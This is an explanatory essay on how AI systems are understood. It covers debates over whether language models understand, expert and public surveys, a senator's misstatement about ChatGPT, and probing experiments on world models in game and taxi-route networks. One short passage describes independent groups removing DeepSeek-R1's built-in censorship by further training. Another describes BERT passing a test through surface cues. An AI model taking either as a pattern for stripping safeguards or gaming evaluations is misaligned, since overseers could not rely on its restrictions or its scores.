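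Test scores have not settled the debate, because a model can score well for the wrong reason. An early language model called BERT came close to human performance on a test about arguments. One item gave the argument that felons should be able to vote, since someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose the right for life. BERT had to choose which statement fitted the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped give away the right answers. When they removed these clues from the test, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

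Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that larger models exploit clues too subtle for people to notice. But they ask whether, if such clues produced abilities equal to human understanding, using them should still be called a "shortcut" or a new kind of understanding. More test results cannot answer this, because the answer depends on what people decide to call understanding. Two years later, *Understanding Understanding* (2024) still described the question as "actively debated".

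### How researchers answer

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural-language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. It asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The analysis covered 327 active researchers. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, so a literacy test that accepted only one answer would have marked about half of them wrong.

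Part of the split may come from different meanings of "understand", which Michael and colleagues deliberately left undefined, asking respondents to use the word as they thought the field should. Agreement rose to 67% for a model that also learned from images or other data, so some doubters objected to learning from text alone rather than to the idea that a machine could understand language. Answers also varied by region, with 61% of respondents in the United States agreeing that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, so a more balanced sample might not have split evenly.

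A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), asked about intelligence instead. It collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields. About 71% did not agree that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and about 60% doubted that future systems built on similar technology would be. When respondents ticked which things they would call intelligent, chatbots such as ChatGPT ranked between ants and amoebas.

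Scepticism varied with field and seniority. About 86% of computational linguists declined to call the systems intelligent, compared with 73% of those who gave AI as their field and about 55% of cognitive scientists. Among senior researchers, 77% declined to call them intelligent, while about 48% of postdocs and 56% of students thought they were. Respondents who wanted to build intelligent technology were also more likely to think it already existed.

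These researchers disagreed less about what intelligence is. More than 80% counted generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as part of it, with no significant difference between fields. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether the systems met a shared standard. Better tests could reduce that disagreement, but 62% thought no adequate test of intelligence existed.

The change of opinion that Højer and colleagues see since 2022 is doubtful. Only 36% of their respondents listed understanding among the things that current systems lack, but the earlier survey asked what was possible in principle. An unticked box is also weak evidence of what someone thinks, since 47% left the box for embodiment unticked even though ChatGPT plainly has no body. Most respondents were Western academics who chose to take part, and they were judging systems much weaker than today's.

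### The senator and the chemistry

In March 2023 Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, posted on Twitter that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He wrote that nobody had built this ability into the model or programmed it to learn the subject, and that it had "decided to teach itself" and then shared its knowledge with anyone who asked. The post ended, "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

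Melanie Mitchell, who had co-written the survey of the debate about understanding, replied that the description was "dangerously misinformed" and that "every sentence is incorrect", and other researchers joined in. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* traced the claim to a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns on the harms of technology. In a recorded version of their talk, they said that models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", but also that they did not mean the models had minds or goals of their own. Murphy's post left out that qualification and added the word "decided".

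Mitchell disputed Murphy's phrase "taught itself", telling The Daily Beast that people give ChatGPT vast amounts of text and train it to predict the next token. Her correction has held up, since OpenAI chose the text and ran the training, though the phrase is close to "self-supervised learning", the technical term for this kind of training. Murphy later called his wording "shorthand" and denied believing that AI learns as a human does.

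**"Advanced chemistry."** Harris claimed that ChatGPT was better at research chemistry than many AI systems trained for the purpose. Chemists who replied to Murphy called its grasp of the subject "superficial and often wrong", according to VICE's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can’t ‘Decide’ to Do Anything*. Their assessment may have been fair in early 2023, but it was soon out of date. *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry* (2024) says language models can predict chemical properties and reactions with "remarkable accuracy", but that chemists must still check the results.

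**"It wasn't built into the model" and "nobody programmed it".** Mitchell (2023), in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, correctly answered that the training data contained plenty of text about chemistry, which removes much of the mystery. But including chemistry texts in the training data is different from programming a model to do chemistry. Engineers did not have to write the rules of chemistry into ChatGPT, and the training procedure did not specify how much chemistry it should learn. On an ordinary reading, Murphy's sentence about programming was close to true, and "every sentence is incorrect" was an overstatement.

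The post's clearest error was the claim "It decided." A model's weights start as random numbers, so before training nothing existed that could have decided what to learn. ChatGPT didn't make its own knowledge available, either. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Gizmodo (2023) that it answers the public's questions because OpenAI "put that kind of interface on it".

Mitchell also made a broader claim, that ChatGPT "has no intentions", which is less secure as a claim about language models in general. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's answers, treated it as a degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that highly capable models "are usefully described as holding beliefs". Beliefs are not intentions, and a useful description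 does not prove that the model has a mind. Still, the result shows that researchers can study such terms experimentally rather than simply ruling them out, as Mitchell did with intentions.

Experts also disagree about sentience. Mitchell wrote in 2023 that scientists knew enough to say that systems like ChatGPT were "certainly not sentient". In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) hold that the question has no empirical answer. They tested only whether models behave as if they believe they are sentient. The models consistently denied being sentient, and classifiers trained on their internal activity gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

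"Something is coming" is a forecast and a political judgement, so explaining how ChatGPT works cannot show that it is wrong. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, criticised it in an interview with VentureBeat, arguing that something was already here and that talk of sentient machines distracted policymakers from it. His example was automated decision-making in tax enforcement, where Black taxpayers were audited at three times the rate of white taxpayers. His argument concerns policy priorities, which people can dispute even when they agree on every technical detail.

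Some of the corrections also contained mistakes. In a note attached to the post, Twitter users called ChatGPT "a system of averages" and wrote that its training "is not actual learning". A language model writes by picking one token at a time, not by averaging words. Researchers call this kind of training machine learning, and whether it resembles human learning is a separate question.

VICE attributed the chemistry to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt. Models can do this, but it doesn't explain the chemistry, which the model learned during training, before it saw any user's prompt. VICE also compared a model passing the bar exam to a computer with an open textbook, which again treats the model as a database. The Daily Beast called ChatGPT "a predictive text bot like the one on your phone" and concluded that it could not teach itself "really anything at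 all". The same article listed GPT-3.4, which never existed, as one of the models behind ChatGPT.

Murphy accused the critics of trying to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology". Mitchell found this ironic, since many of the critics wanted the same transparency and accountability from technology companies that Murphy did. Murphy stayed with the subject despite the ridicule. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, reports that in June 2025 the senator published an essay accusing leading AI companies of a "fraud" on the American people and arguing for more regulation. Murphy had said in 2023 that handing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous. That worry did not depend on ChatGPT having decided anything, so correcting the error gave Murphy little reason to change policy.

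### Folk theories among experts

Experts use slogans like the phone comparison as readily as journalists do. "Stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, including Timnit Gebru. It describes a system that stitches words together according to probability but "without any reference to meaning". Lin points out that the paper also criticised the size of the models, the origin of their data and the harm that humanlike synthetic text can do. "A blurry JPEG of the web" began as an analogy with image compression. Such phrases become folk theories when people take them out of the original argument and treat them as a complete account of what a model is or could become. Lin also finds the opposite habit in phrases that play up models' abilities, such as "proto-agents" and "superhuman reasoners".

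To locate the errors, Lin draws four distinctions that the slogans blur. Lin separates how developers trained a model from what the deployed system can do, and the probabilities a model has learned from any one output. Lin also separates information in the weights from information in the context or in storage outside the model, and competence at a task from agency, meaning having beliefs and goals of one's own. Lin uses these distinctions to sort six common misconceptions, each of which contains some truth.

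| Misconception | What is true in it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete, or stochastic parrots | Their basic training is next-token prediction | Further training and tools change what the deployed system can do |
| They are the average of the internet | They learn the patterns of a huge body of text | Bland answers usually come from product settings, and other settings give other answers |
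| They just memorise their training data | They can reproduce some passages | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| They remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use | The product may store conversations and put them back into the context |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Further training changes the weights themselves, and the original model was not neutral either |
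| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a humanlike mind | Competence does not prove agency, and a lack of agency does not cancel competence |

The idea that a model's restrictions are a removable filter is only partly true, as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 shows. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. But some of the censorship is in the model's weights, so it remains when someone downloads the model and runs it without the app. Independent groups have removed much of this censorship by training the model further on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and the model kept its reasoning ability.

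Researchers can check the first five rows of the table, which concern training, output and storage. The last row is harder to check. Lin holds that current systems have no unified beliefs or intentions, while Smolin and Wilder find it useful to describe the most capable ones as having beliefs. These positions may be compatible, since a model could behave predictably on particular questions without having a unified outlook. Lin also acknowledges that the framework does not settle whether models genuinely understand. The objection that experts have no agreed answer therefore applies mainly to the last row.

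### Testing a publisher's rule

Lin applies the same distinctions to the AI policies of scientific publishers, which base rules for authors and reviewers on general views about language models. According to the policies of SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, these systems "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking".

The first step in Lin's test is to identify the level of description a claim concerns. This sentence does not distinguish a language model working alone from a deployed system with search and other tools. The next step is to find the distinction the claim blurs, which here is between competence and agency. The sentence treats creative and critical thinking as a single property that a system either has or lacks, but an editor needs to know how well the system does a particular job.

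The evidence on particular jobs is less clear-cut. PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads scientific papers, answered expert-level questions about the literature with 85.2% precision. Experts with PhD-level training, given full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions, scored 73.8%. FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that scores its attempts, has found new mathematical constructions. An editor would probably call the same work critical or creative if a person had done it, though neither result shows that a machine thinks as a person does.

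Lin wants publishers to base restrictions on performance at specific tasks, documented reliability and accountable use. A publisher could drop the sentence about human thinking from its rule and require authors to check whatever a system produced and take responsibility for it. The revised rule would make sense whichever side is right about understanding.

Some of Lin's other examples are less convincing. The Association for Psychological Science warns that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this warning encourages people to see the models as mere text generators. But the warning is true, and an author who reads it may check references more carefully. Lin also doesn't show that better wording would change what authors do. In one analysis that Lin cites, about 70% of journals had an AI policy, yet AI-assisted writing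 was no less common in those journals than in the rest.

### What is settled anyway

Disagreement about "understanding" leaves a great deal that researchers do agree on. Harris and Raskin wanted to alarm their audience and Mitchell wanted to calm the senator's, but they gave the same account of training: developers hide part of a text and adjust the model to predict it. Other facts are equally independent of what "understanding" means:

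- The company chooses the training text and the training method. The model does not.
- A conversation does not change the weights.
- The same question can produce different answers.
- A model can invent references, and it can also reproduce some of its training text.
- Search and other tools can improve a system's answers.
- A high score on one test may not carry over to a slightly different one.
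- Developers cannot fully predict which abilities training will produce, or explain them afterwards.

A legislator can use these facts without joining the debate. Someone drafting a privacy rule, for instance, needs to know where a product stores conversations and who can read them, and neither depends on whether the model understands what users tell it. Researchers can also test whether models build internal representations of the world, even if people still disagree about what to call the result.

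People can be taught true facts and still draw false conclusions from them. Because ChatGPT predicts text, The Daily Beast compared it to the predictive text on a phone, which could lead readers to greatly underestimate what it can do. A course that teaches next-token prediction therefore also has to teach what does not follow from it. Some facts also go out of date. For example, chatbots had no information about events after their training date until products added search.

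Murphy could have made the same point with facts that both sides accepted. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on text that included chemistry, and according to Raskin, people discovered how much it had learned only after its release. That version involves no decision by a machine, and it gives a clearer reason for testing models before release than the original post did.

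## How far the public and the experts disagree

Researchers agree on the basic steps by which a chatbot produces text, so pollsters can test the public's knowledge of them. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, did this with Tavern Research in August 2025, polling 2,301 US adults and weighting the results to represent the country. The institute focused its own analysis on attitudes to AI but released the full dataset. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) uses the data to examine what people knew.

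### The Searchlight poll

Most people knew what chatbots are for. When asked what these tools do, 86% said that they write and answer questions with text. Questions about how chatbots work gave much lower scores:

| Question | Answer marked right | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (39%) | Programmers wrote rules (33%); people typed in answers to millions of questions (23%) |
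| What does it do when it replies? | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned (28%) | It looks up the exact answer in a database (45%); it follows a script (21%); a person writes the reply (6%) |
| What does it mean that AI "hallucinates"? | It makes things up (51%) | It creates images in its mind (21%); too many questions overwhelm it (18%) |

Regular users did no better than other people on the second question. Among them, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. On the third question, 49% of users gave the right answer, compared with 52% of non-users. Frequent users did better only on the first question, which graduates and the youngest adults were also more likely to get right.

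The poll could have missed a modest difference. Its margin of error was 3.2 percentage points for the whole sample, but only about 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and the margin for a group of that size would be nearly 6 points. Still, the poll gives no sign that using a chatbot teaches people how it produces a reply. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, frequent users and self-rated experts also tended to hold views similar to those of people who scored low on its knowledge questions.

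### Marking the answers again

Counting 72% of the public as wrong about how a chatbot replies is too harsh, because many deployed systems search the web and some search a company's own records. Someone who has watched ChatGPT search the web and list its sources has good reason to say that it looks things up. Others may have been thinking of older customer-service chatbots that do follow a script.

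The answer marked right is also incomplete. "Guessing" words describes only the output step and leaves out how the network arrives at its probabilities.

The share of people counted as wrong therefore depends on how much credit the database answer deserves. If *c* is that credit, from 0 for none to 1 for full marks, then:

share counted as wrong = 72% − (45% × *c*)

With no credit, the result is the original 72%. With half credit it falls to 49.5%, and with full credit to 27%, the combined share who chose the script or the human writer.

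Full marks would be too generous because the answer offered was that AI looks up "the exact answer". Even a system that searches writes its own reply from what it finds, and a chatbot can write a poem without looking anything up. Half marks is an arbitrary compromise, but the marking needs to be explained because it can move the headline figure from 72% to 27%.

Some respondents were probably guessing too. The four shares add up to 100%, so either the poll offered no "don't know" option or the figures leave those answers out. If everyone who said a person writes the replies was guessing, and guessers split evenly among the four answers, then 24% of the sample guessed. That leaves only 39% who believed the database answer, 22% who believed the prediction answer and 15% who believed the script answer. Guessers probably preferred the more plausible answers, so even fewer people may have firmly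 believed in a database.

The other two questions have similar problems. Developers do train models on many thousands of written responses, so the people who said that someone typed in the answers were partly right, though wrong about the scale and the main source. A third of respondents made the clearest error, choosing the answer that programmers wrote rules for writing.

The question about hallucination tested whether people knew a piece of jargon. A student who has caught ChatGPT inventing a book may not know that the industry calls this hallucination, and may reasonably guess that the word relates to images. The question therefore cannot support the blog post's conclusion that half the public does not know AI can make things up.

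The post also suggests that believing chatbots use a database leads people to trust them too much. The same people answered both questions, so the dataset could show whether those who chose the database knew less about chatbots inventing answers. The post does not report that comparison, which would in any case measure knowledge rather than trust.

### What people think of as AI

In February 2026 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults to name the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. The question was open-ended, so it did not suggest answers as a multiple-choice question can. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that chatbots were the most common category of reply, at 29%. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or large language models. Only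 3% mentioned search engines.

That low figure is compatible with the 45% who chose the database in Searchlight's poll. Pew asked which technology people associate with AI, not how it works, so a person can think of ChatGPT first and still believe that it works like a search engine. The 8% also does not mean that fiction has little influence. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin found that people who consider fictional AI realistic were more likely to imagine AIs as emotional partners or apocalyptic robots than as tools of surveillance or competitors for jobs, according to *What Do You Think About AI?* in Communications of the ACM.

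Pew's result is most useful as a warning about other surveys. When a pollster asks whether "AI" will be good for the country, one person may be thinking of a chatbot, another of fake videos, a third of a robot, and an expert of a system for reading medical scans. Their answers could differ even if all four agree about each of these technologies.

### Creativity, thought and consciousness

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found the reverse of the common assumption that the public attributes a mind to AI and experts know better. They surveyed 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry and 212 members of the public. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongest disagreement) to 5 (strongest agreement), with 3 as neutral.

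| Question | Practitioners' average | Public's average | Chance that a practitioner scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of being creative? | 2.53 | 1.50 | 73% |
| Is AI capable of generating art? | 2.49 | 1.61 | 66% |
| Is AI capable of thinking and being conscious? | 2.22 | 1.44 | 65% |
| Will AI ever need protections similar to human rights? | 2.29 | 1.75 | 62% |

The last column converts the study's measure of effect size, *r*, into the chance that a randomly chosen practitioner gave a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the public, with ties counted as half. This chance is (1 + *r*) ÷ 2, so it would be 50% if the two groups did not differ. On creativity, *r* was 0.457, which gives 73%.

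Both groups tended to answer "no" to every question, the public more strongly. The difference was largest over creativity, where 74% of the public strongly rejected the idea, compared with 32% of practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that the two groups may mean different things by the word. A model that recombines its training text in a new way may count as creative if creativity means producing new ideas, but not if it requires intention and lived experience.

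Another flaw in the question about consciousness is that it asks about thinking and consciousness together. A practitioner who believes that a model can think but has no experiences cannot answer it accurately. Part of the gap could come from practitioners who answered "yes" only because they believe models can think. A larger survey by Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers and the public about experience separately.

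The sample also limits what the figures can show. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit, industry contacts and SurveySwap, a website where people fill in one another's surveys, and asked participants to pass the survey on. Most respondents were European, over half were Millennials, and all had to read English. About 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. The analysis excluded about a quarter of the 102 people who had identified themselves as practitioners, because they rated their own knowledge of AI as low.

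People with strong feelings about AI may also have been keener to take part. In this sample, 83% of the public thought AI's present effect on society was negative. Only 10% of the public and 33% of practitioners expected a good long-term effect. In a 2024 Pew survey of Americans, the figures were 17% and 56%. The questions and countries differed, so recruitment may not explain the whole gap, but Loakman and Lin's two groups can't be assumed to represent the public or practitioners as a whole.

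Loakman and Lin's survey does not establish their conclusion that the public needs to become better informed about the nature of AI. Respondents who worked in technology did not answer significantly differently from other members of the public, which is weak evidence against a simple lack of technical knowledge as the explanation for the public's views. The public's firm "no" on consciousness also matches what many researchers have told journalists and legislators. Practitioners do not all admire the technology either, since most researchers in a 2025 survey declined to call current systems intelligent.

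### Benefits, jobs and regulation

Pew's own comparison used a much better sample of the public. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random. No complete list of AI experts exists, so the researchers contacted people who had written for or spoken at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as engineering. The results from the 1,013 who replied can't be generalized to all AI experts. Both surveys took place in the second half of 2024.

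| Belief or concern | Public | Experts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% | 52 |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% | 50 |
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% | 39 |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% | 31 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% | 4 |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 55% | 57% | 2 |
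| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 58% | 56% | 2 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The public and the experts disagree most about whether AI will benefit them personally, though about a third of the public said they were unsure. Both groups could be right. Someone who builds a career on AI has good reason to expect to gain from it, and an office worker who fears being replaced may have good reason not to.

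Experts were often more optimistic than the public, but they were more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers (62%, compared with 33% of the public). The public was more likely to expect job losses for musicians, teachers and doctors. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

The experts also disagreed among themselves. Among male experts, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of female experts. In the general public, the figures were 22% for men and 12% for women. Female experts were closer to men in the general public (14 points apart) than to male experts (27 points apart). Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those employed by companies. All of the experts work on AI, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain their differences.

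The rows with small gaps are evidence against the idea that people worry about AI only because they don't understand it. Two-thirds of adults were highly concerned about inaccurate information, although only half of Searchlight's respondents could say what "hallucination" means. People can evidently worry about false answers without knowing the term for them. AI experts and the public were also almost equally likely to want stricter regulation.

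Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Communications of the ACM about a University College London survey in which AI researchers assumed that people distrust AI because their AI literacy is low. Modhvadia's own research suggests that people have nuanced views that do not depend on technical detail. It also found that, in a representative sample of 3,513 British adults, 61% had heard of large language models, but only 18% knew that AI could help determine who is eligible for welfare benefits. For someone whose benefits depend on such a system, knowing about this use of AI is more useful than knowing how language models predict tokens.

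### Agreement on the present, disagreement on the future

The Pew comparison is now two years old, and Pew did not ask what AI could already do. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did ask in August 2026, in a survey that put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One set of questions asked when AI could match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

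The two groups gave similar answers about the present, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. Their expectations for 2030 differed widely. 91% of staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then. Staff thought on average that AI would be able to do 75% of their own work, measured in hours, while employed US adults put the figure at 28%.

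US adults and Anthropic staff agreed about what AI can do today, but not about how much it helps. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes most people as finding AI only modestly useful, "a more clever Google search". The reported time savings partly support that description. But many people evidently expect much more than a better search engine, since nearly four in ten adults expect Nobel-level discoveries within a few years.

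The two polls treated uncertainty differently. US adults could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The analysis excluded them from that question's results. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. If the question about Nobel-level discovery had a typical share of "don't know" answers, the 39% would be only 31% to 34% of everyone asked. The adults also came from an opt-in online panel, and weighting by age, education and income may not fully correct for that. When the pollster repeated the discovery question in September, the figure had risen to 44%.

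In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Park reports that the researchers attribute the groups' disagreement to different experience of what AI can do, rather than different theories of the labour market. That is plausible, since Anthropic's employees use the most advanced models every day. But people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join an AI company, and employees have a financial interest in its success. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. The staff also came from every department, so they were not all technical experts.

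An AI literacy course could correct the belief that programmers write a chatbot's rules, but it could not show that either forecast for 2030 is wrong, because neither can be checked yet. A legislator planning for job losses must choose between uncertain predictions, and the people closest to the technology may be the best informed, the most biased, or both.

### What the surveys did not ask

The measured gap between the public and experts is wide on AI's future and who will gain from it. It is narrow on present abilities, some risks and whether regulation will be too weak. It appears moderate on creativity and consciousness, with the public more sceptical, but the samples are too weak to establish its size. The gap on how language models work has not been reliably measured, because Searchlight compared the public's answers with an answer key and did not give the quiz to experts.

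Existing polls reach enough people to measure what the public understands about language models. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and published findings on their hopes and fears about AI. Nearly half put curing diseases among their top three hopes, and 64% feared job losses. A poll of that size could easily include two or three questions about what a model contains and whether anyone can explain its answers.

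None of these comparisons covers world models. Searchlight's options do not distinguish between a network that predicts words from surface patterns alone and one that predicts them using a world model. A researcher who believes that chatbots have world models and a person who thinks of phone autocomplete would both have to choose "guessing what words should come next", so the quiz would record them as agreeing.

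The surveys also did not ask whether developers can explain why a model gave a particular answer. A third of Searchlight's respondents believe that programmers wrote the rules. They might well expect a programmer to find the rule that caused a mistake, and suspect a company of secrecy if it could not name the rule. A survey could test this by asking the public and researchers the same question: "When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, can the people who built it usually find out why?"

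A poll question about world models would be harder to score because researchers might disagree on the answer, as they did about "understanding". A pollster would need to compare the public's answers with the full range of expert opinion rather than with a single correct answer. Experiments on the models can narrow that range.

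## What experiments show about world models in language models

If a world is simple enough, researchers can test whether a network contains a model of it, because they know exactly what an accurate model would have to contain. They have trained networks on a board game, on routes through Manhattan and on the orbits of planets. These networks have the same basic design as language models and also learn by predicting the next token, but their tokens are moves, turns or positions instead of words.

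### Reading a network and changing it

As a network processes its input, each layer of calculation produces a list of numbers. These numbers are the network's internal activity. A probe is a small separate program that uses them to predict a fact about the world, such as whether a certain square on a game board is empty. Researchers train the probe on cases where they know the answer and test it on new ones. If its predictions on the new cases are accurate, the internal activity contains information about that square.

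A probe's success is weaker evidence of a world model than it sounds. A probe that is too powerful could compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network, so researchers also train the probe on a network with random weights and compare the scores. Even if the information is in the network, it may not affect the output. To find out, researchers have to change how the network represents that information and see whether the output changes.

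In an intervention experiment, researchers alter a network's internal activity until the probe gives a different reading, then check whether the output fits the new reading. This tests whether the internal activity affects the output, whereas a probe alone finds only a correlation.

### A network that predicts Othello moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied both methods to a network that predicts moves in Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times during a game, so a list of moves does not directly show the current colour of each disc.

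The network received only the list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. It had no information about the rules or the layout of the squares. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

The network might have memorised the games. To test this, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, removing a quarter of the tree of possible games. A network trained on the rest still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games that were not in its training data.

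The researchers then used probes to look for the state of the board in the network's internal activity. A very simple probe got more than 20% of squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer of calculation got only 1.7% wrong at best, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The trained network's activity therefore contained a nearly complete picture of the board.

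The researchers altered the network's activity to change the probe's output for one square, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the wrong and missing moves. Over 1,000 positions, altering the activity reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 other boards, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised moves for these boards.

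A strict definition of a world model requires that a simple probe can read it from the network, and the simple probe had failed. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced the failure to the labels the probe was trained to predict. The network represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black, white or empty. A simple probe works with the player-relative labels, and simple arithmetic on the representation is enough to control the moves. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later studies agree that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

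The experiment therefore shows that learning to predict the next token can produce a world model, but not that it always does.

### Valid turns from a bad map

A network can also make legal moves without representing much about the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. A program that ignores the grid and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when the column is full.

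For a more realistic test, the researchers generated turn-by-turn routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained networks to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. The network trained on shortest routes seemed to have learned the city's layout. Nearly 100% of its predicted turns were valid, 97% of its complete routes were the shortest possible, and a probe identified the taxi's current intersection in 91% of cases.

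Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network treated two routes to the same intersection as leading to the same place. If the taxis have the same destination, any continuation that is valid after one route is also valid after the other. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the network scored 0.10, and a network trained on random routes scored 0.50.

They also forced the networks to take detours, replacing some of their turns with other valid turns chosen at random. The table gives the share of routes that stayed valid:

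| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Finally, they tried to draw the map that the networks' routes implied. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. A few stray errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

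### A good map, badly used

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the network trained on random routes to find out whether its internal map was wrong or it was losing track of its position. A map drawn from the network's routes cannot distinguish the two. A probe could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The network also represented which turns were legal at each intersection and, separately, the direction of the destination.

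The researchers confirmed that the network used this map by altering its internal representations. They shifted the taxi's represented position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether the next turn took the taxi there. At 94% of intersections, it did so in more than half of the trials. When they removed the representation of direction, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

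The network failed because it lost track of the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections in a small space, so their representations overlap. On long rides, the signal for the taxi's true location can become weaker than the signal for another intersection, and the network then makes a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the true location. The signal for the true location was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. That situation made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of one of the tests.

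When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of ordinary test rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on a harsh detour test rose from 63.1% to only 71.9%, so the network may have problems besides losing track of its position.

Unlike for the network trained on random routes, the conclusion that the map is incoherent seems right for the network trained on shortest routes. With the shortest-route network, the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. This measure is stricter than the earlier 91%, because it requires high accuracy at each intersection separately.

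Training data mattered a lot in Othello too. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on championship games failed to treat two openings alike for most pairs that led to the same board, while one trained on random games did well. The championship collection was also much smaller, at about 140,000 games. Even so, the pattern is a reason for caution about language models, because people write text for a purpose, and it may resemble sensible routes and expert games more than random ones.

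Larger networks did not always perform better. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers to a taxi network improved it substantially, but widening the layers had almost no effect. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, a network of that paper's narrower design passed 77.5% of detour tests, while a network about 17 times its size passed 63.1%.

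### Predicting planets without Newton's law

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²

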